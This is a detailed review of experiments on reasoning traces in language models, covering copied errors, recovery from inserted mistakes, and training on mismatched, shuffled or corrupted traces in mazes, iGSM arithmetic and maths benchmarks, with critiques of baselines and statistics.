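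Size can't be the whole explanation, because much larger models have copied wrong results. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) took a chain in which DeepSeek-R1 had correctly multiplied 38,697,082 by 4,133,991, changed one digit of the 15-digit product, and gave the altered chain to models. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, adopted the wrong product even though it could reason further before answering.

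On six word problems with one altered digit, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao adopted the wrong digit every time they gave a usable answer. OpenAI's o1 did so about a third of the time, and o3-mini never did. Telling DeepSeek-R1 that the reasoning contained errors and should be ignored helped only a little. Six problems are far too few to rank the models, and the models are now old. Cui and colleagues also found that models noticed larger alterations more often, which supports the idea that the plausibility of the wrong number matters. A small error in a long product is hard to spot without redoing the multiplication.

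A direct test would replace every correct answer in GPT-OSS-120B's AIME chains with a nearby wrong one, leave the calculations unchanged, and vary where the wrong answer appears. Running the same test on smaller models would separate the effect of model size from the effects of plausibility and position.

### How well do models recover when they can continue?

Most reasoning models recover from an inserted error if they can keep reasoning. *Reasoning that Travels* suggests how much being able to continue matters. When the small models could continue from a partial AIME chain, 88% of their first correct answers came before the chain had stated the answer, compared with 5.5% when they were forced to answer without continuing.

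*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* measured how well nine models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters recover from errors in their reasoning. The researchers inserted irrelevant text, wrong steps and invented mathematical facts into the models' own correct chains. One invented fact was that multiplying a two-digit number by 9 always gives 10 less than the number formed by putting a 5 in front of it. One model continued with "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the conditions in the problem.

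When researchers inserted one wrong step 30% of the way through the reasoning, eight of the nine models solved between 94% and 99.8% of a set of logic problems. With five wrong steps, separated by paragraphs of the model's own reasoning, those eight models still solved 85% to 99%. The ninth and smallest model fell from 63% to 46%.

These rates are high partly because the researchers used only problems that all nine models had already solved, so each model could in principle start again from the question. The smallest model may also have solved some of them by luck the first time, in which case its 63% overstates the harm from a single wrong step. When the error was inserted 90% of the way through, the chain had probably already stated the right answer in many cases.

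Recovery depended mostly on which model continued the disrupted chain. Averaged over all types of disruption, QwQ-32B recovered on 97% of problems when it continued chains from the smallest model. The smallest model recovered on 67% when it continued chains from QwQ-32B, barely more than the 65% it achieved with its own chains.

Models often expressed doubt just after an error, and did so slightly more often in attempts that ended correctly. This doesn't prove that doubt causes recovery. Adding "Wait" after a wrong step raised the recovery rate by less than one point, probably because most models recovered anyway. Adding it after the start of an unrelated chain raised the rate by 7 to 21 points.

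Rewording the chain without adding any error caused the most consistent loss of accuracy. Another model paraphrased the reasoning so far, and in a check, 92% to 98% of the paraphrases preserved its meaning. The paraphrases contained fewer expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style. Most models also wrote much shorter chains, which could have lowered accuracy even if they were just as willing to doubt. When a model continues the chain freely, the chain's style can therefore affect the answer by changing what the model writes next.

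Models also write more when they recover from an error. After a wrong step, eight of the nine models wrote 9% to 32% more reasoning than they had originally. The ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about five times as much, but it did the same after a harmless step, so the error did not cause the increase.

These results are much better than those of Yang and colleagues, whose models often failed to recover from irrelevant reasoning. Yang and colleagues replaced the opening of the chain, so the models had no correct work of their own to return to. A model given one bad step in an otherwise sound chain can compare it with the earlier steps.

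## Can a model be trained on reasoning that belongs to other problems?

A model can be trained on reasoning that belongs to other problems, and in one experiment such a model did slightly better than one trained on correct reasoning. Whether mismatched traces help depends on the task. Compared with training on answers alone, they raised accuracy greatly in mazes but lowered it slightly in arithmetic.

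### Mazes with another maze's search record

Valmeekam and colleagues trained models to find a path through a 30 × 30 grid in which some cells are walls. They took the training traces from A*, a standard search algorithm, which works like this:

1. Keep an open list of cells that the search has reached but not yet explored. At first it holds only the start.
2. Give each cell on the list a score, *f* = *g* + *h*. Here *g* is the number of steps from the start, and *h* is the number of steps to the goal if there were no walls.
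3. Close the open cell with the lowest score, and add its free neighbours to the open list.
4. Stop when the goal is closed, and trace the steps back to get the path.

The trace is a log of these operations. The entry "create 5 7 c3 c9" means the search added cell (5, 7), which is 3 steps from the start and at least 9 from the goal. A "close" entry means the search explored the cell. Because the rules are exact, a program can replay a model's log and find the first illegal operation, such as entering a wall or closing a cell that isn't on the open list.

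The models used the Qwen2.5-0.5B architecture, with random initial weights and a vocabulary of 944 tokens. The first was trained on mazes and paths alone, the second also on the correct traces, and the third on the same data but with the traces shuffled among the mazes.

Valmeekam and colleagues published the revised results in 2026. On mazes made with Wilson's algorithm, which have no loops, the model trained on answers alone solved 10.0%, the one trained on correct traces solved 79.9%, and the one trained on mismatched traces solved 83.3%. The residual gain, from mismatched traces over answers alone, was 73.3 points, or 105% of the total gain from correct traces.

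None of the third model's traces was valid. In 59% of them, the first error was closing a cell that wasn't on the open list, usually because the search began somewhere other than the maze's start. In another 31%, the search ran into a wall, and the remaining 10% contained malformed entries. The model had learned to write a search through some other maze and then give the path through the maze in the question.

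### Unfamiliar mazes and repeated runs

Valmeekam and colleagues also tested the models on kinds of maze they had not trained on. Kruskal's algorithm and depth-first search make mazes without loops, like Wilson's. A "drunkard's walk" carves open caves along a random path, and the last method turns 30% to 50% of the cells into walls at random. The table shows the percentage of mazes each model solved. The results for models trained on Wilson mazes come from an earlier version of the paper, and those for models trained on mazes with random walls come from the revised version.

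| Test mazes | Wilson training: answers only | Wilson training: correct traces | Wilson training: mismatched | Random-wall training: correct traces | Random-wall training: mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 4.0 | 50.1 | 51.6 | 40.8 | 45.8 |
| Kruskal | 2.1 | 49.7 | 51.9 | 44.6 | 51.0 |
| Depth-first | 2.8 | 30.8 | 41.7 | 19.9 | 29.0 |
| Drunkard's walk | 0.0 | 2.5 | 26.0 | 62.1 | 95.4 |
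| Random walls | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 56.2 | 89.1 |

Training on the mismatched traces worked at least as well everywhere, and its advantage was largest on the caves. The pattern for random-wall training held when the researchers retrained from different starting weights and when they shuffled the traces differently.

The lead of mismatched traces over correct ones is less secure than this table suggests. In the earlier version, a second permutation of the Wilson traces gave 41.5% on Wilson mazes, below the 50.1% for correct traces, while a separate run of 200,000 training steps gave 70.3% for mismatched traces and 31.9% for correct ones. The earlier models trained on mazes with random walls did better with correct traces (47.0%) than with mismatched ones (23.4%) when tested on the same kind of maze. They were trained on 50,000 mazes, and the revised version used 500,000, which may explain why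 the result changed. In every run on Wilson mazes, both kinds of trace beat answers alone by a wide margin.

### Mixtures and reinforcement learning

Accuracy is high when the training traces are all correct or all mismatched, and lower when the two are mixed, which produces a U-shaped curve. The next table shows three mixtures for models trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes. "Valid" is the percentage of correct answers that came with a valid trace.

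| Mismatched share | Solved (%) | Valid (%) | Solved after reinforcement learning (%) | Valid after reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 64.7 | 84.9 | 82.5 | 91.9 |
| One half | 61.8 | 81.2 | 87.9 | 73.6 |
| Three quarters | 60.0 | 30.3 | 91.2 | 13.2 |

Kambhampati and colleagues, some of whom were also on the maze team, take the curve as a sign that a model needs a consistent pattern to fit, whatever the pattern means. That is plausible, but the curve alone doesn't rule out other explanations, since a mixture also gives the model fewer examples of each kind of trace and two procedures to learn instead of one.

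The reinforcement learning used GRPO, in which the model makes several attempts at each problem (16 here) and learns from those that score above the group's average. The reward depended only on the answer. Accuracy rose for all three mixtures, and rose most for the model trained on the largest number of mismatched traces. For that model, the share of all mazes with both a correct path and a valid trace fell from about 18% to 12%, so all of its improvement came from correct paths with invalid traces.

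Accuracy also rose in models trained only on mismatched traces, although their traces remained almost entirely invalid. In models trained only on correct traces, the share of traces without any error rose from 42.6% to 47.8% after Wilson training but fell from 39.7% to 32.8% after training on random walls. Rewarding right answers therefore did not consistently make the reasoning more or less valid.

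### The check on a pretrained model

To test whether the results carry over to a pretrained model, Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the A* log written in English sentences. The table shows the percentage of mazes solved.

| Test mazes | Before fine-tuning | Answers only | Correct traces | Mismatched traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 1.3 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
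| Kruskal | 1.5 | 98.5 | 99.9 | 98.2 |
| Depth-first | 1.3 | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
| Drunkard's walk | 14.5 | 61.5 | 53.4 | 38.1 |
| Random walls | 0.2 | 0.2 | 6.0 | 0.7 |

They conclude that their findings can extend to pretrained models, since fine-tuning on mismatched traces raised accuracy on Wilson mazes from 1.3% to 98.0%. But fine-tuning on answers alone raised it to 99.7%, and on the caves, mismatched traces scored 23.4 points lower than answers alone. The check shows that a pretrained model can learn to solve mazes while writing irrelevant traces, but not that the traces helped.

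Valmeekam and colleagues suggest in a footnote that Qwen may have trained on mazes before and needed only to learn the answer format. If so, traces could hardly have improved its results on Wilson mazes. The depth-first mazes are more informative because answers alone left room for improvement. On these, correct traces added 21.1 points and mismatched traces subtracted 1.6, so the content of the traces mattered a great deal for this model.

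### Arithmetic with another problem's solution

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* repeats the experiment on iGSM, a benchmark of synthetic word problems whose solutions a program can check step by step. One problem states that each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the intestine), that each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea, and that each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. It asks how many organs there are in a salt marsh. The numbers wrap around at 23, like hours on a clock, so the solution runs:

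- ilea per manatee: 18
- manatees per marsh: 3 + 18 = 21
- salivary glands per manatee: 21
- organs per manatee: 21 + 18 = 39, which becomes 16
- organs per marsh: 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14

That counts as five operations. The problem also mentions walruses in an estuary, which a good solution ignores.

The researchers trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on 4,096 problems at each difficulty level, including levels beyond the training range. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Operation-matched traces come from donor problems with the same number of operations as the problem they are paired with.

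| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| Mismatched | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| Mismatched, operation-matched | 81.4 | 19.2 | 16.1 | 17.1 |

The mismatched model, which never writes a valid trace, scored 81.7%, while the model trained without traces scored 87.6%. The 81.7% average is high because about 57% of the problems have five operations or fewer, and all the models solve nearly all of those. From five operations upwards, the mismatched model did worse than the one without traces at every level. The gap was widest at ten operations, where the mismatched model scored 36.6% and the one without traces scored 58.2%.

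Matching donors by number of operations tests whether this loss came from traces of the wrong length. A random donor may give a two-step problem a twelve-step trace, so trace length is unrelated to the work the problem requires. Matching changed almost nothing, so trace length was probably not the cause.

On long problems, even the low scores overstate what the models can do, because always answering 0 scores about 15%. Multiplying by zero gives zero, which can carry through to the final answer. At 15 operations the mismatched model scored only about 5 points above that 15%, and at 20 or more neither it nor the model without traces was clearly above it.

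Second training runs with mismatched traces gave 79.9% for random donors and 81.2% for matched ones, so all four runs fell below the 87.6% reached without traces. The no-trace figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the other models sometimes differed by more than five points, so the loss could be somewhat smaller or larger than it appears. The results do rule out a large benefit from mismatched traces, at least in this setting.

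### When the opening of the solution is scrambled

The same researchers trained further models on each problem's own solution, with only its opening sentences scrambled into a single block. Percentages in the first column are shares of sentences, and the baseline for the last column is the no-trace model.

| Sentences scrambled | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 | Share of gain at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
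| 0% | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 | 100% |
| 10% | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 | 99.6% |
| 30% | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 | 68% |
| 50% | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 | 25% |
| 75% | 83.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −33% |
| 100% | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 | −27% |

Scrambling 10% of the sentences did not lower the score, even on problems longer than any in training. With 30% scrambled, the score on problems with 15 operations was still 74.9%, three times the score without a trace. None of these models wrote a valid trace either, because each had learned to begin with a scrambled block that the checker can't parse.

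But a scrambled block can hold real results. In one problem about supermarkets, the readable steps used two correct values, 13 and 22, that the model had written only in the scrambled block. In another problem, the model needed 19 and had apparently worked it out, since 19 was in the block. It used 5 from the block instead and carried the mistake into its answer.

The mismatched models wrote fluent arithmetic that had nothing to do with the problem. One of them wrote almost the same trace, about canned peas and canned broth, for a question about the bones of bass and sharks and for another about geckolike animals in a "newt nook". Only the letters standing for the quantities differed. Its answers, 11 and 7, were right, but every quantity in both traces was 0. Both kinds of model have a trace validity of zero, although the other kind does write down numbers from the problem, in a form the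 checker rejects.

The scores below 15% in the last two rows have a different cause. With 75% or more of the sentences scrambled, the models mostly failed to finish their output on the longer problems, so they gave no answer. The models may also struggle to write useful scrambled text, because the random order can require a result before the numbers needed to calculate it.

### Can a right answer follow a wrong trace?

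A model trained only on correct traces can still produce invalid ones. The iGSM checker accepts a trace if it defines each quantity before using it, takes the right inputs at each step, does the arithmetic correctly and ends with the quantity in the question. On problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of the model's correct answers came with an invalid trace. That share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23.

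At 23 operations, 750 right answers had invalid traces. Nearly half of these traces did not parse, for example because they used a symbol that the model had never defined. Another 377 took the wrong input at some step. Here is how the answer survived in those cases:

| What happened to the error | Traces |
|---|---|
| The wrong input or result had the same value as the right one | 234 |
| A later step multiplied the wrong value by zero | 119 |
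| The wrong value affected later steps, but the answer still matched | 20 |
| No later step used the wrong value | 4 |

Many of these right answers survive errors because of the benchmark's design. With only 23 possible values and many zeros, a wrong input often makes no difference, which would happen less often in ordinary arithmetic. The finding is still a reason not to treat a right answer as proof of a right derivation, especially on problems harder than those in training.

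The checker can also accept a trace that leads to a wrong answer, because it compares the inputs of each step with the required ones but not how the step combines them. At 23 operations, 109 traces passed the check and ended in a wrong answer. Nearly all such traces that the researchers examined at lower levels multiplied the right quantities in the wrong pairs, such as the number of crocodiles by the number of bones in a lizard.

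The maze models could also produce a correct path without a valid trace, or a valid trace without a matching path. In the earlier version of the paper, a model trained on correct traces produced a valid trace before 95.2% of its correct paths through Wilson mazes. On the caves, the same model solved only 2.5% of the mazes, and 4.0% of those solutions had a valid trace. In the revised results, 8.2% of the traces obeyed the search rules throughout but were followed by a path that didn't match the trace.

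A valid trace may also reveal less about a model's own choices than it seems. Standard iGSM traces contain only the steps a question needs, and earlier researchers took the equally economical traces of trained models as evidence of planning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* tested this by training a model on solutions that calculate every quantity in the problem. At 15 operations, only 40% of its traces left out all unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% after standard training. When the researchers asked about a different quantity in the same problem text, the standard model also sometimes added unneeded steps. Of these steps, 89% to 97% belonged to the solution of the original question, so the model had partly learned which calculations usually appear.

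### Why do mazes and arithmetic give different results?

The table gives accuracy in percent on the tasks where the researchers also trained a model on answers alone. It includes results from the earlier version of the maze paper for Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares.

| Task and model | Answers only | Correct traces | Mismatched traces | Residual gain (points) |
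|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson mazes, small model | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 | +73.3 |
| Wilson mazes, Qwen3-8B | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 | −1.7 |
| Sokoban, small model | 18.1 | 1.1 | 2.3 | −15.8 |
| iGSM, up to 15 operations | 87.6 | 100.0 | 81.7 | −5.9 |
| iGSM, exactly 15 operations | 24.7 | 98.8 | 19.9 | −4.8 |

Only one of the mismatched-trace scores of 98.0%, 83.3% and 81.7% is a gain over the answers-only column, though all three would look like successes without that comparison. The Sokoban result also shows that the division isn't simply between search puzzles and arithmetic. Mismatched traces did no worse than correct ones in Sokoban, as Valmeekam and colleagues point out, but both did much worse than no trace. The test puzzles needed longer solutions than the average training puzzle, so part of the problem may have been generalising to longer outputs.

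The results may differ between the two tasks because the tasks get harder in different ways. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* suggests that unfamiliar mazes change the layout within a grid of fixed size, whereas more operations in iGSM require a longer sequence of calculations, each depending on the last. A model can do a few such steps internally, which fits the near-perfect scores on short problems without any trace. Beyond that, it needs to write down intermediate results, and it can't do that in a trace about canned peas. Accuracy at each level supports this explanation for iGSM, but it is untested as an explanation of the difference between the tasks, because nobody has varied the number of dependent steps in the mazes while holding the rest constant.

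The form of the answer may also matter. An iGSM answer is one number, but a maze answer is a list of moves, and each move the model writes can help it find the next. The model may therefore depend less on the trace for mazes. This can't be the full explanation, because the model trained on answers alone also wrote out its moves and solved only 10.0% of the mazes.

Trace length is another possible explanation. An A* log takes about five tokens per entry, so a search that creates and closes 300 cells produces about 3,000 tokens, far more than an iGSM solution. The extra forward passes might let the model check many cells in parallel before its first move, much as rows of dots help on some other tasks. Researchers could test this by training the maze model on rows of dots as long as the traces. The iGSM results suggest that extra tokens aren't enough on that task, since fully scrambled solutions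 did worse than no solutions.

Kambhampati and colleagues offer, as speculation, the explanation that a regular preamble is easy to learn and somehow prepares the model to answer. This is also untested. The near-identical traces about canned peas brought no gain in iGSM, even though they are about as regular as a preamble can be, so regularity alone doesn't seem to be enough.

Finally, the traces might help the model during training, not while it is answering. A small model starting from random weights has to learn which cells are neighbours and how to count distances, and a log from another maze still shows both. Qwen3-8B learned to solve Wilson mazes almost perfectly from answers alone, so the small model's 10.0% may be due more to the difficulty of learning the task from paths than to any need to write something first. Researchers could test this by making the small model trained on mismatched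 traces give the path immediately. If it still solved most of the mazes after some practice with that format, the benefit would come from what it had learned from the traces. If its accuracy fell back towards 10%, it would need to write the irrelevant search each time.

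## Which kinds of damage to training traces lower accuracy?

Swapping whole traces between problems, as in the maze and arithmetic experiments, changes all of a trace's content at once. Li and colleagues instead damaged traces in one way at a time. They also started from a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, that already solved 84.8% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition problems. In their paper's subtitle, they conclude that structure, not content, is what matters. Their results give much stronger support to the claim that structure matters than to the claim that content doesn't.

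### One model, many damaged versions

QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, generated the traces, and Li and colleagues kept 4,618 that ended in a correct answer. Each trace contains a long record of thoughts, with false starts, checks and changes of approach, followed by a tidy written solution.

To damage the content, the researchers replaced digits with random ones, removed reflective phrases such as "Wait", or trained instead on an equal number of traces that ended in a wrong answer. To damage the structure, they had another model split the reasoning into steps at each backtrack, self-check or break. They then shuffled the steps, deleted them or replaced them with steps from other problems' traces. These structural changes left the written solution intact.

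They fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen on each version. The table shows average accuracy on the mathematics tests MATH-500, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

| Training traces | Average (%) | Share of gain, printed baseline | Share of gain, recalculated baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 56.7 printed, 54.2 recalculated | 0% | 0% |
| Correct | 66.3 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 | 67% | 73% |
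| Reflective phrases removed | 63.0 | 66% | 72% |
| 50% of digits corrupted | 64.2 | 78% | 83% |
| 70% of digits corrupted | 62.0 | 55% | 64% |
| All digits corrupted | 2.7 | −563% | −424% |
| One third of steps shuffled | 62.3 | 58% | 67% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | −6% | 16% |
| One third of steps deleted | 62.3 | 58% | 67% |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 | −75% | −38% |
| One third of steps from other problems | 63.7 | 73% | 78% |
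| All steps from other problems | 44.5 | −127% | −79% |

There are two baselines because the paper contains an arithmetic error. It gives an average of 56.7 for the untrained model, but that model's four scores average 54.2, the figure the paper gives elsewhere. The total gain is therefore about 12.2 points, not 9.6. The recalculated shares are better, though the ranking is the same either way.

Corrupting 70% of the digits in the training traces removed 36% of the accuracy gain from training on correct traces, or 45% with the printed baseline. The model trained on corrupted traces still kept 93% of the performance of the one trained on correct traces, because the untrained model already had most of that performance. Li and colleagues write that the content of individual steps has "minimal impact", which is a fair description of overall accuracy but not of the gain from training.

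Structural damage lowers accuracy more than content damage only when it affects at least two thirds of the steps. With a third of the steps shuffled, deleted or replaced, the models averaged between 62.3% and 63.7% accuracy, no worse than with 70% of the digits corrupted.

Small differences in the table mean little. AIME has only 30 problems and AMC has 40, but each makes up a quarter of the average, so one AIME problem changes the average by 0.8 points. Training on wrong answers lowered the average by 3.2 points, and three AIME problems account for 2.5 of those. Accuracy was also lower after removing 20% of the reflective phrases (62.3%) than after removing all of them (63.0%), but this difference is probably noise.

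The large differences are more reliable. On MATH-500 and OlympiadBench alone, which have many more problems than the other benchmarks, training on traces with wrong answers kept 80% of the accuracy gain, and training on traces with 70% of their digits corrupted kept 52%. Models trained on traces with fully shuffled, deleted or foreign steps all did worse on average than the untrained model.

### What the damaged models write

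The models trained on shuffled steps learned to write in a shuffled order. Over 92% of their responses opened with a phrase such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. They also referred to calculations and cases that had never appeared. This happened because most steps were cut at points where the reasoning turns back, so a shuffled trace usually opens by correcting something the reader hasn't seen.

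Models trained on steps from other problems wrote steps that made sense individually but didn't connect, such as a "Case 2" with no "Case 1". The average length of their responses, in tokens, shows another change:

| Training traces | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,551 | 4,838 | 7,234 | 13,088 |
| All steps shuffled | 5,613 | 8,661 | 12,167 | 18,054 |
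| All steps from other problems | 5,383 | 5,137 | 5,407 | 5,304 |
| All steps deleted | 482 | 609 | 595 | 620 |

After training on correct or shuffled traces, the model wrote more on harder tests, but after training on foreign steps it wrote about 5,300 tokens on every test. The cause is unclear, because replacing the steps generally preserved the length of each trace and kept the written solution to the right problem.

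The shuffled-step model wrote more than the correctly trained one and used more reflective phrases, yet it kept only 16% of the gain, so long, reflective-looking output is not enough to produce the full gain. Chen and colleagues found small losses in mathematics when models only read a chain with its lines shuffled, but the loss is large when a model learns to write in that order.

The deletion result is harder to interpret because deleting thoughts also shortens the training traces. The model trained on traces with all the thoughts deleted learned to give short solutions and scored below the untrained model. Li and colleagues got an even lower average, 43.8%, by training on undamaged short solutions from a public dataset. A score below the baseline can therefore come from replacing a model's own way of solving problems with a less effective one. Deleting two thirds of the steps gives a partial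 check on length, because the resulting model wrote about eight times as many tokens on AIME as the untrained one but had a slightly lower overall average.

### Does content really not matter?

Corrupting every digit did more damage than any other change in the experiment, reducing average accuracy to 2.7%, even though it altered only the content of the steps and not their order. The way the digits were corrupted may explain why accuracy collapsed between 70% and 100% corruption.

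Li and colleagues replaced each selected digit with a random one from 0 to 9, which is the original digit one time in ten. At 70% corruption, the right digit therefore survives with probability

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37

and each of the nine wrong digits appears with probability 0.07. The right digit is still about five times as common as any other, so a model that learns these frequencies and picks the likeliest digit will usually pick the right one. At 100% corruption, all ten digits are equally common and nothing in the traces favours the right one. On this account, the model tolerates 70% corruption because a good deal of correct content survives it, and not because the numbers are unimportant.

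However, the collapse in accuracy is weaker evidence about reasoning than its size suggests. A model that has learned to write random digits will also write them in its final answer, so it could fail even if its method were sound.

Training on steps from other problems damages content and structure together. Shuffled steps are also in a meaningless order, but they are about the right problem. The model trained on steps from other problems scored 11.5 points lower than the one trained on shuffled steps, a larger drop than the 10.3 points lost by shuffling correct traces. Some of that difference may come from contradictions between steps about different problems, but the simplest reading is that the steps' relevance to the problem matters a good deal.

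The experiment doesn't include complete mismatched traces, which have foreign content in a sensible order, so it can't separate the effects of order and content for this model.

### Traces that end in a wrong answer

A wrong final answer is a mild form of damage, because most of the reasoning before it can be right. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of training data for smaller models: correct solutions written by people, model-written traces with a correct answer, and model-written traces with a wrong one. Gemma-2-27B-IT wrote the traces, making 64 attempts at each problem. Where possible, the researchers took one attempt with a correct answer and one with a wrong answer for the same problem.

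The table shows each fine-tuned model's best accuracy, in percent. MBPP is a set of short Python programming tasks. The last column is for human solutions paraphrased by Gemma-2-27B-IT.

| Test and model | Human | Model-written, wrong answer | Model-written, right answer | Human, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B | 29 | 40 | 38 | – |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 59 | 58 | – |
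| MATH, Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 19 | 23 | 20 |
| MATH, Gemma-2-9B | 30 | 32 | 34 | 37 |
| MBPP, Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 26 | 29 | 28 |
| MBPP, Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 43 | 49 | 45 |
| MBPP, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 45 | 47 | 46 |

Training on traces with wrong answers gave higher accuracy than training on correct human solutions in every row. The margin is only two points on MATH (ten problems out of 500), but it is 11 and 20 points on GSM8K. Each score is the highest reached on the test at any point in training, which somewhat inflates the results for every condition.

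Wrong-answer traces can beat human solutions as training data and still lose part of the gain that right-answer traces give. Before training, Gemma-2-2B solved 12% of the MATH problems with no worked examples in its prompt and 17% with four. Wrong-answer traces kept 64% of the gain from right-answer traces when measured from the 12% baseline, and 33% when measured from the 17% baseline.

Chandra and colleagues explain the results mainly by how likely the model was to write such text before this training. They measure this by the loss at the start of training, which is higher for less likely text. For Gemma-2-2B on MATH, the loss was 0.86 for human solutions, 0.57 for right-answer traces and 0.58 for wrong-answer traces. Familiar text may be easier to learn from because the model doesn't also have to learn a new way of writing.

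The paraphrases test this idea. The instructions were to keep the solutions correct and add no new details, so ideally only the wording changed. For Gemma-2-9B, the paraphrased solutions worked better than any other data. But paraphrasing lowered perplexity, another measure of how unpredictable a text is, only from 3.996 to 3.873. This drop is small for a gain of three to seven points on MATH, and the paraphrases may have helped in other ways, such as by making steps more explicit.

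Another of their experiments shows that closeness alone does not determine accuracy. They had Gemma-2-27B-IT write completely flawed traces, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with right-answer traces. Accuracy on MATH was 18% when a quarter of the traces were flawed, 14% at half, 12% at three quarters and 8% when all were. The right-answer set alone gave 23%. Its starting loss was almost the same as the fully flawed set's 0.59, so the 15-point difference came from the correctness of the content.

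The flawed traces also help explain why ordinary wrong-answer traces work. Chandra and colleagues read ten wrong-answer traces from Gemma and found only minor problems in six. Of ten right-answer traces for the same questions, four were fundamentally flawed. One of these split the ways to choose four courses into overlapping cases but still reached the correct total of 9. Sorting traces by their answers therefore only roughly separates good reasoning from bad.

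Sound steps in a wrong-answer trace may help less when a task demands an exact sequence. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 34% accuracy after training on right-answer traces but 18% with wrong-answer ones. The gaps were similar for the other two models.

*Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to larger models, using traces written by Qwen3-8B. On mathematics tests, training on wrong-answer traces produced 78% to 106% of the gain from right-answer traces, across four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and one Llama model. This roughly agrees with Li and colleagues' 73%. On general tests outside mathematics, the models trained on wrong-answer traces scored about 10 to 15 points higher than those trained on right-answer traces.

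Tian and colleagues attribute that advantage to the variety of mistakes in the wrong traces, but scoring problems make this explanation uncertain. They had another model classify the errors in the mathematics traces, and it put 71% in a category called "evaluation system" and only 5% under logic. If that category means what its name suggests, many of the supposedly wrong traces may have been marked wrong because of faulty scoring. Scoring was also a problem on the general tests, where the untrained Llama model got 0.47% on MMLU-Pro. Guessing would give about 10%, so the scoring program must have missed most of the model's answers. Some of the advantage outside mathematics could therefore come from answers that were easier to extract.

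### Which steps can go?

Li and colleagues deleted steps at random, but Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, show that the effect on accuracy depends on which steps are deleted. They fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 1,000 traces and tested it on AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and MATH. Training on full traces gave an average accuracy of 73.5%. Keeping 200 steps from the two ends of each trace and deleting the middle gave 75.2%, while keeping the same number of randomly chosen steps gave 70.9%. With Qwen3-8B, the scores were 63.9%, 64.5% and 58.2%, in the same order.

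Traces with the middle cut have a small advantage over full traces, but it comes mostly from AIME, so it is safer to conclude only that the cut did no harm. Cutting the middle leaves one gap between two long, coherent stretches, whereas random selection leaves gaps throughout. The middles also tended to contain repeated checks and abandoned attempts. This supports the view that connections between steps matter, but it also means that deletion in general can't be called harmful or harmless.

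Rewriting the traces lowered accuracy more than either kind of cut. When Claude Sonnet 4 compressed them while trying to keep the essential reasoning, average accuracy fell to 60.1%. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the compression disturbed both the wording and the structure. It also shortened the traces, so the result doesn't show which change lowered accuracy.

The structure of training traces can affect accuracy even when the traces are undamaged. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports that removing the most frequently branching traces from the training data improved results across benchmarks. Branching here means switching between approaches, which is part of the style that Li and colleagues wanted their model to learn.

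A cleaner test of order would keep all the content and leave every sentence readable. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes such a change, though its purpose is to stop others from training models on published traces. GPT-4o rewrites each trace so that every intermediate conclusion comes before the steps that lead to it. A person can still follow the argument, but a model that learns this order has to state each result before working it out.

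### The same kinds of damage with ten examples

The closest replication of Li and colleagues' experiment used far less data. In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, on ten examples at a time for 20 passes. They left out AIME and AMC because they are too small to be reliable tests. The table gives averages over five other mathematics tests, with the nearest condition from Li and colleagues for comparison.

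| Training examples | Average (%) | Share of gain | Share in Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Correct | 64.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong answers | 62.6 | 94% | 73% |
| Steps shuffled | 52.4 | 56% | 16% |
| Garbled characters | 51.6 | 53% | – |
| Mismatched solutions | 46.7 | 34% | −79% (foreign steps) |
| Answers without steps | 8.3 | −112% | – |

In both experiments, wrong answers lower accuracy the least, shuffled steps lower it more, and mismatched material lowers it the most. The results for mismatched material are only roughly comparable, because Yang and colleagues describe their mismatched examples as reasoning that doesn't fit the final answer, which may not mean reasoning from another problem.

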